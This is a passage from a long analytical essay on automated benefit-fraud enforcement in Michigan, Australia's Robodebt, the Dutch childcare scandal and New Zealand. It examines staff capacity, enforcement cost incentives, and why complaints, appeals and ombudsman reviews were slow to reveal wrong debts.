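The gap between the 85% reversal rate for computer-only cases and the 44% rate for staff cases does not by itself show how much an investigator adds, because the agency did not divide similar cases between computer and staff at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as ones that had also involved contact with the claimant, so people who never replied were probably more common among the computer-only cases. A finding based on a claimant's failure to reply is easy to overturn, whoever made it. Investigators may have had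 a lower reversal rate largely because they had better evidence to start with.

The review excluded 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals, which could also have widened the gap. People who had been in contact with an investigator were more likely to know about the accusation in time to contest it. If the wrongly accused people in that group appealed more often, more of their cases were excluded, and 44% understates how often findings involving an investigator were wrong.

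The two groups are also hard to tell apart. In the agency's files, "batch" marks a step that MiDAS carried out. Employees opened the fraud cases against Cole and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but "batch" entries show that MiDAS then moved them from pending to closed within seconds. In Mendyk's case this happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. The agency's counts also changed, from roughly 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May 2017 to 22,589 referred to an investigator by August.

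Even when an employee made the decision, they could be applying the same logic trees. Michelle Davison's file shows employees' names beside almost every step. The agency mailed her questionnaire to an address where she said she no longer lived, and the post office returned a later notice as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address in December 2014, but it never resent the questionnaire, and it issued another fraud finding against her in January 2015. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

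So the comparison cannot show whether investigators prevented any errors, let alone how many. The 44% is still informative because, by the agency's own classification, investigators had handled about 9,900 false findings. Many of these resulted from spreading wages across weeks. In the May 2017 figures, this practice accounted for about 4,900 reversals among 14,454 reviewed cases, or roughly one case in three. If those findings had been sound, the reversal rate would have been about 13%. Having staff on a case did little to stop this error, because spreading wages was the agency's policy. In a settlement announced in February 2017, the agency agreed to keep obtaining wage records that it could match to particular weeks.

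## Did limited staff capacity protect people?

Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its investigators had handled. That figure is awkward for a popular explanation of these scandals, in which a slow human process kept people safe until software replaced it. The explanation may still be partly right, because a shortage of staff time can protect people in four ways:

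- An office that can pursue only a few cases has to select them, and it has good reason to pick the strongest.
- Somebody works on each file and can give the person a hearing.
- Staff time puts a ceiling on the number of decisions a week, and so on the number of wrong ones.
- An employee who thinks a rule is wrong can refuse to apply it, or report it.

Limited staff capacity protected people, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Centrelink investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year because it could not afford more, which spared the people behind the other 280,000 from investigation.

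### Street-level and system-level bureaucracy

Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the standard account of how such offices work. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over benefits or penalties. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A statute may require a claimant to be available for work, but an officer decides whether a man who spends his mornings caring for his mother meets that requirement. The same discretion lets the officer hear an explanation or decline to apply a rule.

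Lipsky did not think that heavy caseloads made officers careful. Many take the job hoping to help individuals, then find that they have too many clients to treat anyone individually, so they develop shortcuts for processing people in categories. These shortcuts are fair at best, and at worst involve favouritism and stereotyping. Officers who stay in the job often come to believe that their clients are getting the best anyone could offer. Two of the four protections therefore conflict, because cutting staff limits how many decisions can be made but also leaves each officer less time to listen.

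Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed two Dutch agencies as computers took over this work, one of which awarded student grants. Its officials once knew many of their students, phoned them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. By the early 1980s, officials mostly accepted or rejected decisions the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. A decade later, students were starting to enter their own data, and the clerks were disappearing too.

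Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, no employee handles an individual case unless someone complains. The staff who remain design the system, manage it or answer the public.

Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, for example if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras photographed the number plate and a central agency sent the fine without anyone reviewing it. A missing sign no longer reduced the fine. At first the agency left its telephone number off the penalty notice, much as Centrelink left its compliance team's number off Robodebt letters in 2016.

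This change moved discretion to the system's designers, lawyers and programmers, who decide what a vague term means for everyone at once. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers of the student grants system adopted a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. An official who misread those rules would have got only his own students' grants wrong, but the designers' reading went into the algorithm that processed every student's grant.

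However, the old officials could also be unfair. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis point out that an expert system cannot see who came by car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson (2000), which found that decisions were much more legally sound when such a system supported them fully. Most of the errors arose when the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily.

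### Independent and common errors

Suppose an office has 1,000 caseworkers, and each decides 20 cases a year under the same rule. Each has a 5% chance of misreading that rule, independently of the others. About 50 caseworkers would misread it, and they would get about 1,000 of the 20,000 cases wrong. The total would vary little from year to year, because between 30 and 70 caseworkers would make the mistake in more than 99 years out of 100.

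Now suppose one program decides all 20,000 cases, and there is a 5% chance that its programmers misread the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 5% of 20,000, or 1,000, but the program will get either all 20,000 cases wrong or none.

| | 1,000 independent caseworkers | One program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of misreading the rule | 5% each | 5% |
| Expected wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
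| Usual result | 600 to 1,400 wrong | None wrong |
| Result one time in 20 | Little different from usual | All 20,000 wrong |

The caseworkers are preferable for two reasons, even though the expected harm is equal. First, a tribunal that can hear 2,000 appeals a year can handle their mistakes, but it could not handle 20,000 wrong decisions from the program. Second, their mistakes are easier to detect because caseworkers can disagree. If a supervisor gives the same file to two caseworkers picked at random, there is a 9.5% chance that exactly one of them has misread the rule, and the conflicting answers show that something is wrong. Running the program twice on the same file gives the same answer, so the repetition would not reveal an error.

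However, the program's owners can test it before they use it, which might bring the chance of a misreading well below 5%. Once they find the fault, a single correction fixes every later decision, whereas managers would have to find and retrain the 50 caseworkers one by one. But the expected harm from the program equals that from the caseworkers only if the agency does not use the program to take on more cases.

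The comparison also makes the caseworkers look safer than they are, because their mistakes are never fully independent. They learn the rule from the same manual and answer to the same managers. Suppose that each year there is a 4% chance that the manual is wrong and everyone misreads the rule. Otherwise, each caseworker has a 1% chance of misreading it alone. The expected number of caseworkers in error is still about 50 (0.04 × 1,000 + 0.96 × 10). But in most years only about 10 get it wrong, and in one year in 25 all 1,000 do, which makes the office much more like the program than like a group of independent caseworkers.

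Some arguments for keeping staff leave out the mistakes that employees share. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a proposal from the bank Santander's AI laboratory, describes human roles as a "non-correlated resilience layer", meaning that people do not fail in the same way at the same time as the machines. Its formula for the resilience a firm loses by automating a role counts the automated systems that depend on the role, but has no term for employees who all learned the same mistake.

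That kind of mistake can last a long time. In 2020 Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits service, wrongly told an Auckland hotel worker that she would have to wait months for a benefit because she had received a redundancy payment. Her case manager said she had applied the rules that way for many years, according to RNZ's *WINZ says wrongly denied benefits due to 'isolated practice issues'* (2020). Within weeks, 244 people had come forward with concerns about their own redundancy payments, and some of those who contacted RNZ described cases from the early 1990s (RNZ, 2020). The agency told the minister that these were "isolated practice issues", implying that the errors were independent. Claims spanning some thirty years suggest that at least some staff had learned the same wrong rule, although reports prompted by a news story cannot show how common it was.

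### A harsh rule applied by hand

In the Netherlands, officials and judges applied a ruinous rule for more than a decade. From 2005, the tax authority paid parents an advance allowance towards childcare, and parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the whole year's allowance.

In a hypothetical case, childcare cost €10,000 and the allowance was €9,000, but the parent could prove payments of only €9,500. A proportionate rule would have made her repay 5% of the allowance, or €450, but the all-or-nothing rule made her repay the full €9,000.

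The authority argued that the law left it no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, blamed the courts and parliament as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

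Software contributed to this from 2013, when a risk-scoring model began selecting some applications for officials to check. The authority treated nationality as a sign of risk, so some families came under scrutiny for a bad reason. However, the demand for full repayment came from how people interpreted and applied the law, not from the software.

A hearing did little to help parents under such a rule. An official or judge could accept that a parent had fallen €500 short through an honest misunderstanding and still require the parent to repay everything. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the authority's benefits office, advised in a memo that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on it.

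Limited staff capacity did, in a sense, cap the number of decisions. The Dutch error harmed 40,000 parents over roughly fifteen years, or about 50 a week, while Robodebt's online system was sending 7,000 to 8,500 debt notices a week in late 2016. The comparison is loose because the Dutch figure covers recognised victims, while the Robodebt figure covers all notices, including some for real debts. Although the Dutch error did its damage slowly, the total was enormous because it lasted so long.

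The slow pace may even have helped the error last, because an error that harms a few dozen families a week produces few complaints at any one time, and each family can seem like an exception. Robodebt was much harder to miss. The Commonwealth Ombudsman received 835 approaches about Centrelink in July 2016, when the online system began with a limited release, and 1,563 in January 2017. Even with harm this visible, the scheme continued for almost three more years.

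### Backlog and automatic suspension in New Zealand

Understaffing can cause wrong decisions. In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began requiring about 330,000 people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances each year. MSD suspended the payments of anyone who did not reply in time. Its *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes two failures.

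One problem was a backlog of replies. MSD had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but around 80% did, so staff had more than twice as many changes to process as planned. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped email alerts about new letters. Some replies were still waiting when the deadline passed, and people who had done everything MSD asked lost their payments.

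These suspensions affected 2,460 people on a main benefit and 11,990 receiving supplementary help, such as money towards rent. The two groups overlap, as Waatea News' *MSD Knew Within Two Days* reports, so the total is between 11,990 and 14,450 people, or roughly one for every ten of the 137,000 reviews MSD had carried out. MSD lifted some suspensions before the next payment was due, so those people lost no income.

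The other failure concerned the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs. MSD intended pensioners and veterans to keep the payment even if they missed the deadline for the check, but the legislation lacked the clause to protect it. MSD wrongly stopped the payment for 16,270 pensioners and veterans.

| Who lost a payment | Number | Would faster processing have prevented it? | Would it have helped to keep paying until an official had read the file? |
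| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People on a main benefit who had replied | 2,460 | Yes | Yes |
| People with supplementary help who had replied | 11,990 | Yes | Yes |
| Pensioners and veterans entitled to the winter payment | 16,270 | No, if they had not replied | Only if the official questioned the law |

The Public Service Association (PSA), the union for state employees, blames job cuts for all of this. It says in *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026) that the ministry has cut more than 700 roles, almost 10% of its workforce. More staff would surely have shortened the backlog, but they would not have supplied the missing clause. The number of replies that needed real work was also more than double the forecast, and a workforce a tenth larger probably would not have been able to handle them.

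The backlog caused suspensions because the deadline took effect whether or not anyone had opened the form. If MSD had kept paying people until someone had read their replies, the same backlog would have caused late reviews and some overpayments instead. Staff time still limited how fast MSD could read people's replies, but it no longer limited how fast MSD could suspend their payments. This is worse for people than an office that does both slowly, and probably worse than one that does both quickly.

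The winter payment error also shows that staff noticing a problem can achieve little. According to Waatea News, an employee asked on April 30, two days after the season's payments began, why some clients had lost theirs. Staff, clients and MPs' offices then asked more questions. For three months they were told that the system was working as the legislation intended, which accurately described the law. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until August 13, fifteen weeks after the first query. An official deciding each suspension by hand would have had to follow the same statute, and might well have stopped the payments too.

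### When nobody opens the file

Whether scarce staff time protects someone depends largely on what happens if no official gets to her case. When Centrelink left a person's discrepancy alone, nothing happened to them. But scarce staff time hurts a person applying for a benefit, because she gets no benefit money until an official handles her claim.

In the book chapter *Rationing Services*, Lipsky describes how understaffed offices keep applicants waiting or put them off. One New York City welfare office closed its doors at noon to avoid admitting more Medicaid applicants than its staff could process that day. At seven of the city's welfare centres, officials cut the acceptance rate for new cases by 17% by tightening the application process, including by asking for more documents. Some of the people they turned away were presumably ineligible, but requiring more documents also excludes eligible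 people who cannot get them. Lipsky adds that agencies often have little interest in reducing delay, because working faster would strain their resources further.

Jim Shannon, an MP from Northern Ireland, told Parliament that, according to official internal figures, people there waited an average of 58 weeks for a reassessment of whether illness or disability limited their ability to work. A few had waited seven or eight years, which he called extremes (Hansard, *Work Capability Assessment Timescales*, 2026). Such delays protect people who have recovered, who may keep a payment for more than a year, but harm those whose health has worsened, who may wait just as long for extra money.

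A staffed office doesn't necessarily make correct decisions, either. MSD aims to pay at least 95% of beneficiaries correctly. It paid 82.7% correctly one year and a smaller share the next, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries paid incorrectly*. The ministry attributed this to complicated cases and to staff having to work across several computer systems.

### Which protections the evidence supports

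The cap on how many decisions staff can make each week is the best-supported protection, because it follows from arithmetic and held even in the Dutch case. It only slows harm, so an error that lasts fifteen years can still reach tens of thousands of people. It also protects people only from action the state takes against them, and it makes applicants wait.

The evidence that selection protected people is good but less direct. As Robodebt moved from people with the highest risk scores to those with lower scores, a larger share of the people it contacted turned out to have no debt, though the lower-ranked cases only partly explain the increase. Selection also works only as well as the ranking it uses, and a ranking that treats nationality as a sign of risk adds a new injustice.

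A hearing can correct individual cases when the official has the evidence and authority to change the initial decision. Centrelink staff did this for the six complainants whose debts they reassessed. Dutch officials generally lacked that authority, or believed they lacked it, and Michigan's investigators were applying the agency's own policy of spreading wages. Hearings are therefore a poor defence against a mistake in the rule, although they work well against mistakes about someone's circumstances.

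Refusal has the weakest record of protecting people. Employees in New Zealand and the Netherlands saw that something was wrong and told their superiors, who carried on. The warnings were informative, but they stopped no wrong decisions until someone more senior acted on them.

The two best-supported protections, the limit on the number of cases and the choice of which to pursue, do not depend on a caseworker's judgement. An agency that automates its decisions could keep both by setting a weekly limit and taking the strongest cases first.

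## Why does enforcement expand when an extra case costs almost nothing?

When automation makes each case cheap for an agency to pursue, weak cases start to pay for themselves too, at least in the agency's own accounts. The agency could still pursue only its strongest cases, but it would have less financial reason to.

### The cutoff rule

Suppose an agency counts only its own money. A data match suggests that someone owes a sum S, the probability that the debt is real is p, and pursuing the case costs the agency c. On average the case brings in p × S, so the agency gains by pursuing it when

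p × S > c, or equivalently p > c ÷ S

An agency breaks even on a case when the probability that the debt is real equals c ÷ S, the cost of pursuing the case divided by the amount at stake. If A$1,000 is at stake and an officer's review costs A$400, this cutoff is 40%. If an automatic letter costs A$5 instead, the cutoff is 0.5%, so the agency breaks even if one letter in 200 goes to someone who owes the money.

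An agency that ranks its cases well takes the most promising first, so the people it adds as the cost falls are the least likely to owe anything. In this invented example, a data match has flagged 1,000 people:

| Chance of a real debt | People | Real debts | People who owe nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 380 |

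When a review costs A$400, the agency pursues only the first two groups, and 120 of those 300 people (40%) owe nothing. When a letter costs A$5, it pursues everyone, and 740 of the 1,000 people (74%) owe nothing, although the data match is just as accurate. The 700 extra letters cost A$3,500 and recover A$80,000, so the accounts show a success even though 620 of the 700 recipients had no debt.

This calculation assumes that only real debts bring in money. Suppose instead that one in ten people who owe nothing pay anyway, because they cannot disprove the debt or never see the notice. Even a letter to someone who certainly owes nothing then brings in A$100 on average. Each letter costs A$5, so every one is worth sending and no cutoff remains. The agency counts these payments as recoveries until someone forces it to refund them, as the Australian government eventually had to do for 381,000 people.

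The evidence from Robodebt mostly fits this pattern. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that 76.8% of cases in the targeted risk categories led to a debt in Centrelink's 2015 pilot, compared with 69.6% of cases overall. But about 20% of people were cleared after a first letter in late 2016, which is within the range of 17% to 25.5% under the old manual process between 2007 and 2010. Under the rule, that share should have risen after such a large expansion.

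Averaging is the most likely explanation. A person an officer would once have cleared could now fail to reply and be counted as a debtor. The later figure of 48% does not isolate the effect of weaker selection either, because the department had also changed its procedure.

### The cost the agency leaves out

The rule includes the agency's cost for each case but leaves out the burden on the person, which the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call administrative burden. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), they divide it into learning costs (finding out what the state requires and how to provide it), compliance costs (the time and money spent on forms and evidence) and psychological costs such as stress and stigma. They argue that these burdens are often a political choice and fall hardest on people with the least money, time or health to deal with them.

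Robodebt put compliance costs of this kind on recipients, several of whom complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Ms D, whose debt staff later reduced, had payslips, a diary of her hours and a tax return, but still could not work out how to enter her fortnightly earnings. She asked for a reassessment online and said she learned by text message at two the next morning that the decision stood. Ms M, who disputed a debt of A$533.33, had at least eight contacts with Centrelink in three months and was still waiting for an outcome in February 2017.

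Mr J's debt was only A$92.28. He spent more than 90 minutes on three phone calls about it, went to a service centre, and tried several times to use an online system that he said kept crashing. The department removed the debt once he had stated his earnings over the phone. At the minimum wage then, A$17.70 an hour, his time on the calls alone was worth nearly A$30. When he claimed compensation, the department accepted that its communications might have been "inconsistent, frustrating and confusing". But it refused to pay because he had suffered no financial loss, in effect giving his time no value, as the cutoff rule does.

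To put the claimant's cost into the rule, call it b. A case is now worth pursuing only when

p > (c + b) ÷ S

If a letter takes its recipient ten hours to deal with, and an hour is worth A$25, then b is A$250 and the cutoff rises from 0.5% to 25.5%. In the example above, the agency would again pursue only the first two groups, the same 300 people as when each review cost A$400. Distress is much harder to value in dollars, but every A$100 added to b for it raises the cutoff by another ten percentage points.

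The two weaker groups would still be left out if the formula counted the burden only for people who owe nothing. One could argue for this change on the grounds that people who really were overpaid should bear the trouble of sorting it out. The formula would then be p > (c + b) ÷ (S + b), which gives a cutoff of 20.4%.

The benefit side is also open to argument. Recovering an A$1,000 debt moves money from one person to the taxpayers without making the country A$1,000 richer, so counting the full sum as a gain sets the cutoff too low. But checks may prompt people to report their earnings more carefully, which the rule also leaves out.

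The agency itself will also spend more than the A$5 letter on each case. In the 2015 pilot, 40% of recipients contacted the department after the first letter. If each contact took A$50 of staff time (an invented figure), the average case would cost A$25 and the cutoff would be 2.5%. Robodebt's managers similarly underestimated how much help people would need.

### Savings promised in advance

A savings target can push an agency past the stopping point set by the cutoff rule. Suppose an office has promised to save A$1 million and expects each letter to bring in A$500 on average, so it plans to send 2,000. If the letters bring in only A$100 each, the office has to send 10,000 to keep its promise, even though the low return suggests that many recipients owe little or nothing and is a reason to review the method.

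According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission found that projected savings of more than A$4.7 billion were a "fundamental driver" of the decision to put Robodebt in the 2015–16 budget, although officials had not tested it adequately and its designers did not think it was ready. The Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal would mislead Cabinet and stayed silent. She knew that the minister wanted the scheme and that the government could not achieve the projected savings without averaging people's income.

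The online system had many faults once it was running, but because of the focus on savings it was "never an option to stop". In December 2016, as public complaints grew, the government announced further welfare compliance measures, and the expected savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. Any minister who then halted the programme would have had to find the money elsewhere. The Commission recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such forecasts and give them to the finance department, which could then test a savings figure before the government relied on it.

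### Michigan's penalty fund

Penalties lower the chance of success at which a case becomes worth pursuing, even if the cost of the case stays the same. Michigan's fourfold penalty turned a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 bill, so a $400 review was worth doing if its chance of success was above 8%, and a $5 letter was worth sending if its chance was above 0.1%. One of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran, had drawn $8,946 in benefits and faced a further $43,846 in penalties. If the agency could expect to collect that whole sum, even a $400 review would be worth doing with less than a 1% chance of success.

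The repaid benefits went back to the fund that pays unemployment benefits, but the penalties and interest went into a separate account. Both Charette and Kohl report that this money grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in roughly a year after MiDAS started. The state's own figures show slower growth from a higher starting point. Gielczyk (2019), in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account*, a briefing for Michigan's House of Representatives, gives the account's history by fiscal year:

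| Year to end of September | Revenue | Spending | Closing balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | $16.7m | $32.4m | $3.1m |
| 2012 | $18.5m | $11.3m | $10.3m |
| 2013 (the last before MiDAS) | $26.7m | $1.9m | $35.1m |
| 2014 | $29.4m | $1.1m | $63.5m |
| 2015 | $47.7m | $1.1m | $110.0m |
| 2016 | $61.0m | $11.6m | $159.5m |

The account held $35 million when MiDAS went live in October 2013 and probably passed $69 million in late 2014, which would mean it doubled in about a year. The popular claim that it grew more than twentyfold starts from a balance of about $3 million in September 2011, two years before MiDAS, which was low because the state had just spent $32 million from the account. Some of the growth also came from the state spending very little from the account, since federal money covered most of the agency's running costs.

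Annual revenue is a better measure of what MiDAS brought in. It rose only 10% in the first year, then more than doubled over the next two. The account also receives penalties and interest from employers who pay their contributions late, so not all of the increase came from false findings. Gielczyk says nobody knows how much came from people wrongly accused of fraud.

Whether the money influenced the agency is a separate question. Until 2015 the account could pay only for running the unemployment agency. That year legislators allowed it to pay for workforce training too, and *MCL 421.10*, the Michigan statute that governs the account, now covers both purposes. The next budget took $15.6 million from the account to expand a training programme. By 2017 the state had also used $10 million to cover a shortfall in its general budget, and the House wanted penalty money to replace other state funding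 for training. The Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group, objected that this created "a perverse incentive to collect as much in penalties as possible".

This incentive is unlikely to have produced the false findings, because legislators found new uses for the money in 2015, more than a year after MiDAS began issuing fraud findings, and the agency itself was hardly using the account. Its director switched off the automatic findings while revenue was still climbing, and the legislature cut the penalties in 2017. The stronger concern is that a state can come to depend on the money. For the 2018–19 budget, legislators planned to spend $71.8 million from the account against expected revenue of $36 million. A state that pays for training programmes this way has to find other money for them whenever it makes fewer fraud findings.

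### What cheap processing can do for claimants

Leaving weak cases alone also loses public money. Centrelink's staff once left some 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined. If those had produced debts at the pilot's rate and average size of A$2,546, they would have been worth almost A$500 million a year. That estimate is surely too high, because the unexamined cases ranked lower and the pilot itself used averaged income. But even a tenth of it would be A$50 million a year, and ignoring these cases would be unfair to people whose equally large overpayments happened to rank higher.

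Michigan later had the opposite problem from 2013. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, reports that state auditors examined a 20-month period and found that the state's unemployment agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time, possibly missing $840 million, though it might not have collected all of that money. In its reply, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) agreed that it had not yet programmed MiDAS to apply the required penalties in several federal pandemic programmes. A software error that affects many cases can let people off as well as accuse them.

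Low marginal cost also lets agencies reach people who qualify for help but never complete the paperwork. Massachusetts offered free health insurance to its poorest residents and for a time automatically assigned a plan to anyone who qualified but had not chosen one. This removed an administrative burden, whereas Robodebt added one. The state later stopped assigning plans, so people had to take one more step to enrol. *Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner, 2022) found that this step cut enrolment by 33%. The people who missed out were disproportionately young, healthy and disadvantaged.

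Automatic renewal works similarly and can also go wrong on a large scale. Before a state asks people to fill in renewal forms for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, it must try to confirm from its own data that they still qualify. In September 2023 the federal agency in charge announced that systems in 30 states had been checking eligibility by household instead of for each member. Children can qualify at higher family incomes than their parents, so many had lost cover they were entitled to. Nearly half a million people, many of them children, were due to get it back.

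Errors in claimants' favour harm them less but may be harder to notice, since few people complain about being paid too much. Charette describes an automated system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that rated veterans' disabilities much more generously than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million assessments.

Cheap data matching could also find people whom an agency has underpaid. Comparing Centrelink's records with tax records would reveal people who overstated their earnings as well as those who understated them, and a letter to either would cost the same A$5. But an agency that counts only its own money would never write to someone who overstated her earnings, because the more likely she is to be owed money, the more the agency can expect to lose. It will therefore look for underpaid people only if the law requires it to, or if the government counts paying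 them as a gain.

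## Could complaints, appeals and audits have shown the error early?

An agency can't find wrong debts by looking at its accounts, because a wrong debt that someone pays looks the same as a correct one. It needs people to object or someone to re-examine the files. Australia and Michigan both had evidence from these sources long before they stopped issuing such debts. But only a small and unrepresentative share of the people affected complain or appeal, and officials could interpret the same number of complaints or appeals as a sign of failure or success.

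### One tribunal, two percentages

Someone who disputed a Centrelink debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that decided the case afresh. Between March 2016 and March 2017, the tribunal set aside 960 of the 2,699 Centrelink debt decisions appealed to it (36%) and varied another 132, according to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017). Most of these debts probably predated the online system. A tribunal source told the newspaper that Robodebt cases would take at least six to eight months to come through, and by the end of February 2017 only 106 people had applied to the tribunal about a Robodebt debt. A decision that was set aside also didn't always mean that the department had got the sum wrong, since the tribunal could waive a debt that would cause serious hardship.

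Later figures cover Robodebt alone. The news site YourLifeChoices reports that the tribunal had decided 416 cases by the end of March 2018. It left 265 debts unchanged, varied 10 and set aside 141. A department spokeswoman replied that the cases set aside were less than 0.1% of reviews "completed with a debt".

Both sides had their arithmetic right. Critics divided 141 by the 416 cases the tribunal had decided and got 34%. The department divided 141 by every income review that had ended in a debt, whether or not the person appealed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report of April 2019 records 136,722 such reviews up to January 2017 and another 253,394 by October 2018. Any total above 141,000 puts the share below 0.1%, which makes the department's statement true.

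Neither percentage is an error rate, because the first covers only people who appealed and the second treats everyone who did not appeal as correctly billed. Suppose there were 200,000 debts by March 2018. The tribunal had changed 151, confirmed 265 and not looked at the rest. From those facts alone, the share of wrong debts could be anything from under 0.1% to over 99.8%.

The choice of denominator also flattered the scheme in the Ombudsman's 2019 report, which recorded a fall in the share of people cleared after a first letter, from 17% to 12%. It divided by letters sent, but in the later period most cases had not finished. As a share of finished cases, the number cleared went up:

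| | July 2016 to April 2017 | May 2017 to August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First letters | 225,588 | 673,524 |
| Cases closed without a debt | 38,760 | 79,844 |
| Debts raised | 139,613 | 211,347 |
| No debt, as a share of letters | 17% | 12% |
| No debt, as a share of finished cases | 22% | 27% |

(Some cases began in one period and finished in the next, so the shares are approximate.)

### How many rulings went against averaging?

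The tribunal's reasons gave a more specific warning than its results. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He made five such rulings that year, according to the Canberra Times. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Justice Kyrou, 2024) reports that 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 questioned averaging and about 114 accepted it.

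These counts are compatible. The five are Carney's rulings alone, from one year, while the 431 come from the tribunal's whole first tier over about six years. Some of the 431 held that averaging was unlawful, and others only that it left the tribunal unsure of the amount. The 141 are debts set aside for any reason by March 2018, four years before the count of 431 ends. The 114 decisions on the other side carry less weight than their number suggests, because the Royal Commission found that they had not considered the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times.

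Outsiders could not have made this count at the time, because first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. The department received the decisions but did not appeal or stop averaging. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission she had not read Carney's ruling. She said her branch of 40 could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

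Anyone who had picked out the roughly 545 tribunal decisions that dealt with averaging and read three at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that ruled against it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to their senior executives every quarter how often the tribunal overturns their decisions, how many cases they settle and how many applicants withdraw. Settlements belong in that report because an agency that settles its weakest cases before the hearing will seem to lose very few.

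### Why complaints stayed under 1%

By the end of February 2017, complaints to the department came to less than 1% of the letters it had sent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought this was partly because staff had resolved many people's problems by reassessing the debt, without recording a complaint. Ms D said she had gone to the complaints service for a review, but the department had no record of a formal complaint. It also seems not to have counted Ms C's email to the minister about her suicidal thoughts.

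Reassessments are a better measure of the error than complaints. By the end of April 2017 the department had reduced 22,666 debts, some of them to zero. That was 16% of the debts it had raised and about 10% of the letters it had sent. Per letter, reductions were at least ten times as common as complaints.

Other people never objected. A person had to know about averaging to complain about it, and Carney thought the most vulnerable would "assume Centrelink knows that there really is a debt" and try to pay it off.

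The department later wrote to 114,653 people who had debts from before late May 2017, inviting them to ask for a review if they believed the decision was wrong. Only 4,857 got in touch, and 707 (0.6%) asked for a review. The letters went by ordinary post or email, so some probably never arrived. The wording the Ombudsman quotes from them doesn't mention averaging.

Complaints to the Ombudsman about the data matching fell from 459 in January 2017 to 80 in December 2018, with a rise to 126 in October 2018. The Ombudsman attributed the rise to the department's increased activity, "rather than significant new systemic issues". That was probably right, but it didn't rule out an existing error. If a system keeps making the same error at the same rate, complaints will rise and fall with the number of cases it handles, without revealing any new issues.

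The share of debts that staff later reduced also fell, from 16% before May 2017 to 8% afterwards. The Ombudsman credited the department's improvements, but a change in whose cases the department was handling could explain the fall equally well. From February 2018 it was working through people who had not replied to its letters or had not completed the process, and they were presumably less likely to ask for a reassessment. The share could therefore have halved without the debts becoming more accurate.

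### What the Ombudsman meant by "accurate"

In April 2017 the Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS" (the department) when it made the decision. It reached this view partly because the data match had not changed and about the same share of people ended up without a debt as under the old process. It had also examined the system's rules and found that they gave the right answer if a person entered her earnings fully and correctly.

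The Ombudsman's standard tests whether the software followed its rules. The woman in the earlier example, whose employer reported the wrong end date for her job, owes nothing. But her A$4,550 bill follows correctly from the information the department held, so it is accurate by that standard.

The Ombudsman saw part of this gap and suggested testing a sizeable sample of debts that included people who had never replied. Such a test would have come close to measuring the error. But the Ombudsman did not include it in the formal recommendations, and instead asked for a "comprehensive evaluation" and more thought about the risk of recovering too much.

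The department hired PwC consultants, who worked alongside its staff and produced no final evaluation report. In early 2018 the department did test a new tool on 2,155 cases, to see whether it could predict how a review would turn out. The tool correctly predicted 93% of the cases that ended with no debt. However, the department compared the tool's predictions with the scheme's own results, so a tool that reproduced every false debt would have passed. In 2019 the Ombudsman found that the department had met the recommendation.

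### Michigan's 8%

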